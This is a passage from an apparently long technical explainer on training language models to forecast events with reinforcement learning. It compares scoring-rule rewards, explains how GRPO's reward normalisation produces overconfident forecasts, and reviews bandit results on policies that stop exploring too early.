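The five scoring rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family, which *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) proposed as a way to choose how much weight each threshold gets. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, peaking at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%.

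The table shows averages over five forecasts per question. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Tokens are the words and word fragments the model writes.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
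| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and discrimination, and the log-trained model had the best log score and calibration. But the first four models are close together. The Brier-trained model leads the log-trained one by 0.0005, while the 95% interval for its improvement over the untrained model runs from 0.012 to 0.031.

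Answer lengths differ much more. The model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much as the one trained with the spherical score and still had the worst Brier score of the five. The differences in length also mean that the runs used different amounts of computation, which makes the comparison of rewards less clean.

### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters with similar scores can make different kinds of error. To look for these differences, Turtel and colleagues used a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped develop for human forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) applied it to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

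Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation between forecasts that tracks the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to it. A forecaster who adds ten points to every probability is biased, and one who adds ten points on some days and subtracts ten on others is noisy. Murphy's decomposition does not separate noise from information. The newer method does so only by assuming a statistical model with normally distributed hidden signals, so its results are estimates.

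This table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Negative numbers mean the component got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For four of the rewards, most of the improvement came from less bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and only 28.5% of the test events happened, so the training probably taught them mainly how low the base rate is. Information, the component closest to sensitivity to evidence, improved less.

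Noise can be reduced without training, so the noise column is less impressive than it looks. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training with the Brier reward.

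Most of these results come from a single training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, the log-trained models now had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and average discrimination was 74.0% for both. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the difference between the two rewards' averages. The log reward kept its advantage in average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run (0.063) had a larger error than the best Brier run (0.059).

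The decomposition held up better. The Brier-trained models again had more information, and the log-trained models had less bias and noise. This is consistent with their equal discrimination, because extra noise can cancel the benefit of extra information in any single forecast. The statistical model gives each of these differences a probability above 99.9%, but with only three runs per reward, that figure is a poor guide to what other training runs would produce. The study also used only one base model and one set of news questions, and the training settings were not tuned for each reward.

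### Finite training or a limited model?

The five forecasters did not fit the pattern of the two-group example, where the model can't express the truth and training on each rule leads to a different compromise. In that example, training finds the best compromise available, so the model trained on a rule always has the best expected score on that rule. But the model trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models, and the models trained with the spherical and Beta(2,8) rewards each came third on their own rule.

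Some of this may be luck in the test questions. Otherwise, some of the models had not reached the best forecasts they could make, so the study is mainly evidence about finite training. With only 200 training steps, the result depends on how strongly each reward separates the forecasts the model happens to produce. Suppose one rollout forecasts 2%, another forecasts 10%, and the event happens. Their log rewards differ by 1.61 and their Brier rewards by 0.15. For forecasts of 45% and 53%, the differences are 0.16 and 0.08. The log reward therefore concentrates learning on low probabilities much more than the Brier reward does.

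Beta(8,8) does the opposite, giving a threshold of 50% more than a thousand times as much weight as one of 10%, so it hardly rewards a model for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. The rule is still strictly proper, and with unlimited data even that tiny reward would count. But in a short training run on questions that mostly resolve to no, the rule gives the model almost no guidance, which may explain this model's poor calibration.

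A language model can also output any probability for any question, and nothing obvious forces it to keep two reports 0.2 apart. It is more likely to be limited in what information it detects and how well it interprets that information, and such limits need not make it miscalibrated.

### When a limited model is still calibrated

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its probabilities would improve its expected score. A remapping changes every forecast of a given probability to the same new value, such as every 20% to 5%.

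This follows because the scoring rule is strictly proper. If events given 20% happen 5% of the time, replacing 20% with 5% improves the expected score. If the frequencies already match the reports, each report is already the best single number for the occasions when the forecaster uses it.

The model with a fixed gap fails this test because changing its forecasts from 0.20 to 0.05 and from 0.40 to 0.55 would improve its score, though the model cannot make that change itself. The model that always outputs 0.30 passes because no other constant would score better. So a model can be calibrated even if it cannot output the true probabilities, provided that training leaves no remapping of its forecasts that would improve its score.

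Real models meet such a condition only approximately, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for small errors. They allow only gentle remappings, which change a forecast f to f + η(f), where η cannot vary faster than f itself. Let G be the largest improvement in the expected Brier score that such a remapping can achieve. Let E be the smooth calibration error, the largest possible average of (y − f)η(f) when η also stays between −1 and 1. Then

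E² ≤ G ≤ 2E.

If little improvement is available, the calibration error is small, and vice versa. In the two-group example, the best gentle remapping of the Brier compromise gives 0.10 and 0.50, so G = 0.02, while E = 0.015.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fail the condition. Błasiok and colleagues describe data in which an event never happens when x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its forecast just to the left of zero is below 50%, although the true probability there is 50%. It could also produce a constant forecast of 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but training favors the S-curve because it has a better log score.

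Deep neural networks have an advantage here because extra layers can remap their outputs. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that good training seldom leaves such an easy improvement unused. This would explain why many networks are calibrated but still far from the truth. For a network to be calibrated on new data, the remaining gain from remapping must also be small on that data. Older image classifiers memorised small training sets and were badly calibrated on new images.

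Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theory to language models. They asked models each question 50 times and measured a model's confidence in an answer by the share of its responses that had that meaning. Their theory predicts that a model will be calibrated if it was trained only on a proper loss and can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. In more than 650 experiments, models with only their original training were nearly always calibrated when they answered directly. They were miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned first, and many models that had also been given other kinds of training were overconfident.

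An outcome-trained forecaster is in a better position because it states its probability after reasoning. If its reasoning points to 70% but such events happen 60% of the time, it only has to learn to write 60%. The experiment with five rewards fits this. Four of the trained models had calibration errors between 0.043 and 0.057, not far above the 0.02 to 0.03 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get by luck on so few questions.

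### Easy cues in place of evidence

Calibration does not show which evidence a model uses. Suppose that bills pass 90% of the time when party leaders have scheduled a vote and 10% of the time when they haven't, and that both cases are equally common. In the training questions, news reports describe a bill as "expected" to pass in 95% of the scheduled cases and 5% of the unscheduled ones. A model that looks only for this word should report 86% when it appears and 14% when it doesn't. It is then perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.09 for a model that checks the schedule.

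The model that checks the schedule gets a better score, but the word alone provides most of the available gain. The rest comes from the one question in twenty where the word and the schedule disagree. If they never disagreed, both models would make the same forecasts and get the same score under any scoring rule, however many questions the developers added. The difference would appear only after journalists changed how they used the word. If the word became unrelated to scheduled votes, the score of the model that relies on it would worsen from 0.12 to 0.38.

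Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such habits shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. A network may learn a shortcut even when the training data contain a better cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, created data with one cue that indicated the right answer 90% of the time and a less reliable cue that they made easier to extract by amplifying its signal. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less reliable cue. In a test with images, a standard network relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle, although the colour of a smaller square was more reliable.

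This happens because training changes the network fastest in the directions to which its output is most sensitive, and a strong or simple signal dominates those directions. Hermann and colleagues show mathematically that this preference appears in a common kind of nonlinear network but not in linear ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds that cues shared by most of the training examples have a similar advantage and keep a large influence on the output even after training.

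These experiments used small networks and image classifiers. A language model, by contrast, begins forecasting with a great deal of knowledge about politics and economics, so causal evidence may be easier for it to use. But it has also learned many associations between the wording of news and what usually follows, and a reward based on outcomes reinforces whichever of these predict well.

### Do larger models close the gap?

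The choice of scoring rule may matter less as models grow. A model that can express the truth has the same best forecast under every strictly proper rule, and a more capable model should come closer to that forecast. Buja and colleagues argue that the choice of rule matters more for rigid models, such as linear ones, than for flexible ones. Martin and Loaiza-Maya (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, also find that training on a particular score brings its intended benefit only if the model is sufficiently compatible with the true process.

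But the evidence on size is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares untrained forecasts on prediction-market questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the base rate, and the 32-billion-parameter version about matched it. Four Claude models, none newer than version 4.6, all had Brier scores near 0.19, with no significant improvement from one version to the next.

Calibration does not reliably improve with size either. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and calibration error among the models for which their theory predicts calibration. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does find that larger models are better calibrated, but this is because they were right more often, while models of every size typically stated confidence between 80% and 100%. Larger models may even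 rely more on shortcuts, since Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers increased their networks' reliance on the easy cue.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) offers a more direct test. If more capable models were approaching the truth, their scores should improve under every proper rule. The researchers asked 28 language models to forecast simulated strategy games, including how much money an empire would have. They scored yes/no forecasts with the Brier score and forecasts of amounts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. At the longest horizon, their CRPS was worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The two rules also gave conflicting results when the researchers calculated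 both from the same forecasts, so the question format did not cause the conflict.

The more capable models were better at spotting rapid growth and extrapolated it further, so they produced enormous upper estimates when the growth stopped. A question about whether the amount will pass a single modest threshold hardly penalizes this, because an upper estimate ten times too high can give the same answer as one a thousand times too high. In simulated epidemics with exponential growth followed by decline, the correlation for CRPS was −0.62. With linear growth followed by a similar drop, it was +0.61, so larger models had the expected advantage on simpler series.

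The models in this study had not trained on these outcomes, and training with CRPS might correct the fault. Context sometimes helped. When told that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models became the better forecasters. Similar context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

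## GRPO's overconfident forecasts: when the update does not follow the expected score

A model can learn to forecast 99% when the true probability is 70% if the training algorithm distorts the rewards before using them. This can happen even when the model is able to output the true probability, the reward is strictly proper, and there are unlimited outcomes to train on. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced such a distortion to the original form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards.

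For a rollout with reward Rᵢ, the original advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε),

where R̄ is the mean reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All the rollouts for a question share one outcome, so s depends on that outcome. Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, all four forecasts are fairly good, and their Brier rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.057. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation is 0.168. The division therefore shrinks the lesson of a miss about three times as much as the lesson of a hit.

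Here are the advantages if the true probability is 0.7:

| Forecast | Divided, event happens | Divided, event does not happen | Divided, average | Undivided, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 | +0.005 |
| 0.9 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 | −0.025 |

Without the division, the correct forecast's probability increases the most and 0.9 becomes less likely. Dividing makes 0.9's probability increase the most instead, and the correct forecast becomes slightly less likely. The last two columns are averages over infinitely many events, so more data would not change this.

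The division would not have harmed the group of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the opening section. Those forecasts are symmetric around 50%, so their rewards have the same spread whether or not the event happens. The division causes problems when a model's forecasts lean to one side, as they should when the evidence does.

### A target that keeps moving

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. In a large group, with ε small enough to ignore, the division replaces the weights q and 1 − q in the expected score with q/σ₁ and (1 − q)/σ₀. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, so it still favours one report, but that report is now the probability q̃ with odds

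q̃/(1 − q̃) = q/(1 − q) × σ₀/σ₁.

Now suppose the forecasts cluster tightly around r, with a small standard deviation d. Near r, changing the forecast by a small amount changes the Brier reward by 2(1 − r) times that amount if the event happens, and by 2r times that amount if it doesn't. So σ₁ = 2(1 − r)d and σ₀ = 2rd, which gives

q̃/(1 − q̃) = q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r).

The target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the current forecast's odds. If the forecast is already correct, with q = r = 0.7, the target's odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which gives a target of 0.845. Once the forecasts reach 0.845, the target rises to about 0.93, then to about 0.97, and the forecasts keep drifting towards 1. If the true probability is below 50%, they drift towards 0 instead. The drift disappears only when the true probability is exactly 50%, but then a wrong forecast is not corrected either.

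Switching between the log score, the Brier score or any other smooth, strictly proper scoring rule doesn't help. Under all of them, the expected reward has zero slope at a forecast of r when the true probability is r. So r times the reward's slope if the event happens must cancel (1 − r) times its slope if the event doesn't happen. For a tight cluster, σ₀/σ₁ is therefore r/(1 − r).

Ye and colleagues derive the general version in Proposition 2 of the AlphaBet paper. For any number of outcomes, the target probability of outcome k is proportional to qₖ/(σₖ + ε). With two outcomes and q = r = 0.7, the weights are proportional to 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, so the target for the more likely outcome is again 0.845. The proposition assumes a large group of rollouts that all have the same articles and describes the direction of the next update, not where training ends.

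ε would remove the distortion if it were much larger than the spread of the rewards, but AlphaBet's experiments set it to one millionth, which makes little practical difference. Forecasts written to two decimal places differ by at least 0.01 unless they are identical, in which case all the advantages are zero.

The tight cluster also shows what the division takes away. For forecasts close to r,

Rᵢ − R̄ ≈ 2(y − r)(rᵢ − r̄).

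The Brier score deters overconfidence through the factor y − r. For a forecaster near 90%, this factor is 0.1 when the event happens and −0.9 when it doesn't, so a miss counts nine times as much as a hit. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor's size and leaves only its sign. The update is then equivalent to rewarding the model with the probability it gave to whatever happened, which is the rule from the opening section that favours claiming certainty.

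With two rollouts, this holds however far apart the forecasts are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The margin doesn't matter, as in the winner-takes-all contests of Witkowski and colleagues. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% beats a forecast of 70% seven times out of ten, so the 99% forecast has an average advantage of +0.4.

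### Why the division seemed harmless

DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics, where dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards causes no such trouble. A maths problem has a fixed right answer. If the model solves it with probability p, the rewards are 1 or 0 and their standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). This depends on the model and the problem, but not on a random event in the world. The division therefore makes the average update for the problem larger without changing its direction, by a factor of 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.

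In large groups, this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Both are highest when the model always solves the problem. But the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, so Liu and colleagues dropped it in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

There is also a case for keeping the division, because it can speed up learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spread of the rewards indicates how sharply the expected reward curves as the weights change, so dividing by the spread allows larger steps where the curve is smooth. In the paper's tests on maths problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no significant difference at 7 billion. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the reward for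 a given response never varies. A forecast of 70% breaks that assumption because its reward depends on what happens.

### Twenty categories and two thousand genes

Bereket and Leskovec tested the division on questions whose true probabilities they knew. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of yes answers between 0 and 1, and drew the answers at those rates. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model. For each category, it chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, so it could come within half a percentage point of the true rate. The reward was the log score.

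They compared GRPO with and without division by the spread, along with two policy-gradient methods that do not use this division. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

In a second experiment, they used all four methods to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biological data. The data came from a study that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model had to give the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Half of the correct answers were yes. The model was tested on genes whose effects were not in the training data.

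| Method | Synthetic: calibration error | Synthetic: discrimination | Synthetic: accuracy | Genes: calibration error | Genes: discrimination | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 75% | 0.292 | 69% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 82% | 75% | 0.036 | 72% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 82% | 75% | 0.040 | 72% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 82% | 75% | 0.038 | 72% | 67% |

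In the synthetic test, GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below, as the formula predicts. The favoured side won about 75% of the time, so forecasting 99% gives a calibration error of 0.24, almost exactly the measured value.

Accuracy barely moved in either experiment, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence, but the Brier score would reveal it. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always forecasting 99% or 1%, whichever is closer to the true rate, has an expected Brier score of about 0.245, compared with 0.167 for forecasting the true rates and 0.25 for always saying 50%.

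GRPO also lowered discrimination, so the damage went beyond calibration. If a model assigns 99% both to a category of events that happen 55% of the time and to one with events that happen 95% of the time, no table of corrections can be used to separate the two. Overconfidence that starts as a calibration error can therefore make forecasts insensitive to evidence if training continues long enough.

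The experiments also rule out clipping and memorisation as explanations for GRPO's overconfidence. PPO and GRPO often limit, or clip, how much an update can change the probability of an output, which can also bias the update. In the synthetic test, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 whether clipping was absent, ordinary or very strict, while the undivided methods' error never exceeded 0.008. Memorising outcomes can also make a model overconfident, but in the gene experiment the other three methods remained well calibrated after the same 16 passes over the data as GRPO.

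GRPO's result on the genes looks worse than it had to because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models at the same point in training, which was the best point for the other three. GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier, so stopping its training early would have given a better model. This fits the theory. In simulations with a true probability of 70%, the division did little harm while forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%. It began to favour overconfidence once they clustered around the true probability, and did so more strongly when they approached 100%. Training can therefore improve a model at first and then make it overconfident.

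### The division in news forecasting

The same fault appears in forecasters trained on world events. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Polymarket questions, one with standard GRPO and one without the division. Neither had other safeguards. The standard model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the other model. One question was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Macron. The standard model's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares do not measure calibration, but a forecaster should not give probability zero to something that could happen.

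Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled test with AlphaBet's model, GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it with a Brier reward and with a log reward, each time with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. These are the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps, with the Brier score on its original scale from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts (of 3,188) |
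|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, so training with the division made the model worse under both rewards, while training without it made the model better.

The Brier-reward comparison overstates how much the division worsened the valid forecasts. Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible score, and the divided version produced 118 more of them. Leaving out each version's invalid forecasts reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. The log-reward comparison does not have this problem, and its gap stays at about 0.09. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the division significantly worsened both scores under both rewards, but the difference in accuracy was not significant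 under either.

In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was to reliability, with little loss of resolution. The divided models were too confident but could still tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. At this stage, a simple correction to their probabilities might have repaired most of the damage, unlike in the synthetic experiment, where GRPO had already pushed every forecast to an extreme.

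### Three candidates

With more than two outcomes, the distortion does not always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens a forecast if the rewards vary least when the most likely outcome happens and vary more with each less likely outcome. Otherwise, it can flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

Suppose one candidate has a 40% chance of winning and two rivals have 30% each. The model's forecasts are close to these numbers, and its rollouts differ only in the probability they give the leader, with the rest split equally between the rivals. This works like a yes/no question about the leader, whose odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Squaring the odds gives 0.44, so the target is 31% for the leader and about 35% for each rival. The division has made the forecast flatter and put both rivals ahead of the candidate most likely to win.

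Ye and colleagues saw mainly sharpening in their runs, even though most of their questions had several possible answers. But a developer who checks only for overconfidence could miss this kind of error.

### What removing the division repairs

Ye and colleagues prove that without the division, the average update points in the right direction again for any group size above one. Later forecasting studies, including AlphaBet and the comparison of five scoring rules, therefore leave the division out.

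The result requires each rollout's reward to depend only on its own output and the outcome. If a developer adds a bonus for rollouts that differ from one another, subtracting the group mean is enough to distort the update. Gao and colleagues show that with two rollouts, the subtraction cancels the bonus entirely. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for matching the spread of human answers to opinion questions. GRPO with two rollouts converged on the most popular answer even without the division, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator that credited each rollout with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

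Luck still affects the update after the division is removed. In the group of four forecasts above, the correct forecast of 0.7 has an average undivided advantage of only 0.015, while the forecast of 0.6 gets 0.215 on a single question where the event does not happen. Training still needs many independent outcomes before the small average advantage outweighs luck.

Removing the division by the spread of the rewards can make training less steady, because the division also keeps updates similar in size across questions. Turtel and colleagues warn that undivided rewards are more sensitive to outliers, although the Brier score limits this because it is bounded. To steady the updates, a developer could divide by the spread of the forecasts instead. The forecasts are the same whether or not the event happens, so this divisor would not favour either outcome.

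Training can produce a flawed model even when the average update follows the expected score. Turtel and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation in all five runs of their scoring-rule comparison, but the Beta(8,8) model was still poorly calibrated. The Polymarket model that mixed languages and wrote broken phrases was also trained without the division. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their models' calibrated predictions do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the chain of thought.

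## The two-armed bandit: policies that stop exploring too early

Even when the average update follows the expected score, training can settle on a worse way of reasoning, because a model is rewarded only for the outputs it samples. The simplest case of this problem is the two-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives its payout, but never finds out what the other arm would have paid.

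Suppose a forecaster can reason about trade disputes in two ways, by starting from what the law requires or by relying on the tone of the headlines. The legal method has an average Brier score of 0.20, and the headline method 0.21. This 0.01 gap in reward equals the expected penalty for reporting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7. Each rollout uses one of the two methods. If the headlines happen to point the right way on the first few questions, training makes the headline method more common, and the model then has fewer chances to learn that the legal method does better.

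This difficulty comes from the reasoning behind a forecast, not from the final number alone. After the event, a developer can calculate the Brier score of every possible forecast, including those the model never made. But nobody can tell what forecast an untried line of reasoning would have reached.

### A learner that reinforces whatever it picks

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit whose better arm always gives a reward of 1 and whose worse arm always gives 0. The rewards involve no luck, so the only randomness is in which arm the learner picks. It picks the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number.

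The learner uses natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy, not by how much it changes θ. With step size α and baseline b, θ changes by

α(1 − b)/p after the better arm, and αb/(1 − p) after the worse arm.

The first change happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average change is α(1 − b) + αb = α. So every update moves the policy toward the better arm on average, whatever the baseline.

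If the baseline is instead −1, the worse arm's payout of 0 is above it, so picking the worse arm lowers θ and makes the same pick more likely next time. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a step size of 0.5, the better arm's probability falls from 50% to 27% after one pick of the worse arm, to 16% after two, and to 6% after four.

Their Proposition 1 states that, for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the learner has a positive chance of picking the worse arm forever. Each pick of the worse arm lowers θ by at least α|b|, so p shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence during an unbroken run of such picks. The chance that the run never ends is the product of all the factors 1 − p. This product is above zero because values of p that shrink this fast have a finite sum. In the example with a step size of 0.5, the chance of never picking the better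 arm is about 24%.

Chung and colleagues also simulated the bandit with a baseline of −1, running it 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner got stuck on the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

These failures can happen even when the average update always moves the policy toward the better arm and so raises the expected score. When p is 1%, a single pick of the better arm would raise θ by 200α, and the average includes this increase. But a learner that never picks the better arm never gets that increase, and more data doesn't help because all of it comes from the worse arm.

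Making the updates less noisy doesn't necessarily help either. In a bandit with three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates can be below 0.7. Picking the second-best arm then reinforces it, and some runs settle on that arm. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best arm, although its updates are noisier. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly how large the best arm's reward is.

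GRPO avoids the simplest form of the problem by using the group's average reward as its baseline. If a group contains both methods and the outcome favours the better one, the update makes the worse one less likely. But if every rollout in the group uses the worse method, the update contains no comparison with the better one.

### How fast is too fast

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this danger. The test measures how quickly the combined probability of all the other arms shrinks when a learner picks the same arm every time. The learner's committal rate for that arm is the largest power κ for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of picks. A learner can be certain of reaching the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm.

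The threshold is 1 because probabilities that shrink like 1/t have a sum that grows without limit (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), so the learner is certain to pick one of the other arms again. If the probabilities shrink like 1/t², the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, and the learner might never pick another arm.

Mei and colleagues study rewards that are always positive and noise-free. Under natural policy gradient, each pick adds at least a fixed amount to the chosen arm's score, so the other arms' probability shrinks exponentially, which makes the committal rate infinite. Plain policy gradient multiplies each step by the probability of the other arms, so its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Its committal rate is exactly 1, the highest rate that passes the test.

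The extra speed of natural policy gradient therefore brings a risk of settling on the wrong arm. Mei and colleagues prove that if an algorithm commits to the best arm and to some worse arm at the same rate, either it always reaches the best arm, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or it converges faster but sometimes on the wrong arm. They suggest running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each run has a 22% chance of getting stuck, five independent runs all get stuck only about 0.05% of the time. To do this with forecasters, the developer would need enough fresh questions to tell which run is really the best.

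### Plain policy gradient always gets there

Plain policy gradient passes this test, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later proved that it reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the learning rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to any constant learning rate. The result allows for noisy rewards, so it covers luck as well as exploration.

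This algorithm gives each arm a score and picks each arm with probability π, which is proportional to e raised to that arm's score. After a reward R, the picked arm's score changes by ηR(1 − π) and every other arm's score changes by −ηRπ, where η is the learning rate and π is the probability of the arm being updated. The proof has four steps.

1. If the learner picks an arm only finitely often, that arm's probabilities over all time add up to a finite number. While the learner picks other arms, this arm's score moves only in proportion to its own probability, so the score stays within finite bounds.

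2. The learner can't end up picking a single arm forever. If it did, the scores of all the other arms would stay within bounds by the first step. The favoured arm's score moves in proportion to the combined probability of the others, which also adds up to a finite number, so that score would stay within bounds too. But if every score stays within bounds, every probability stays above some fixed positive level, and the learner picks every arm infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption.

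3. With two arms, the learner therefore keeps trying both. The better arm's score rises on average at every step, and over time the accumulated progress outgrows the accumulated luck. Its probability approaches 1.

4. With more arms, suppose the learner picked the best arm only finitely often. Consider the worst of the arms it keeps picking. That arm eventually pays less than the policy's average, so its score can't rise without limit, while the best arm's score can't fall without limit. The ratio of their probabilities would then stay bounded. But an arm that the learner picks infinitely often must become overwhelmingly more likely than one it abandons, which is a contradiction. So the learner keeps trying the best arm, and a similar argument eliminates the others one at a time, starting with the worst.

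This is a strong reply to the worry about early bad luck, because the learner never permanently abandons a sound method that starts badly, even without an exploration bonus. The proof requires a finite number of arms, bounded rewards whose averages stay constant, and no two arms with equal averages. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the theorem also holds with ties but does not prove it. Each arm must also have its own score, whereas a language model produces all its reasoning from shared weights. The theorem covers a single choice, and *Small steps no more* does not extend it to sequences of choices, such as a chain of thought, where a learner may get stuck even with unlimited samples.

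The theorem also places no limit on how long the learner needs. In a simulation with four arms, all ten runs at learning rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. At a learning rate of 100, one of ten runs was still stuck after a million steps, and at 1,000, three of ten were.

### What "eventually" costs

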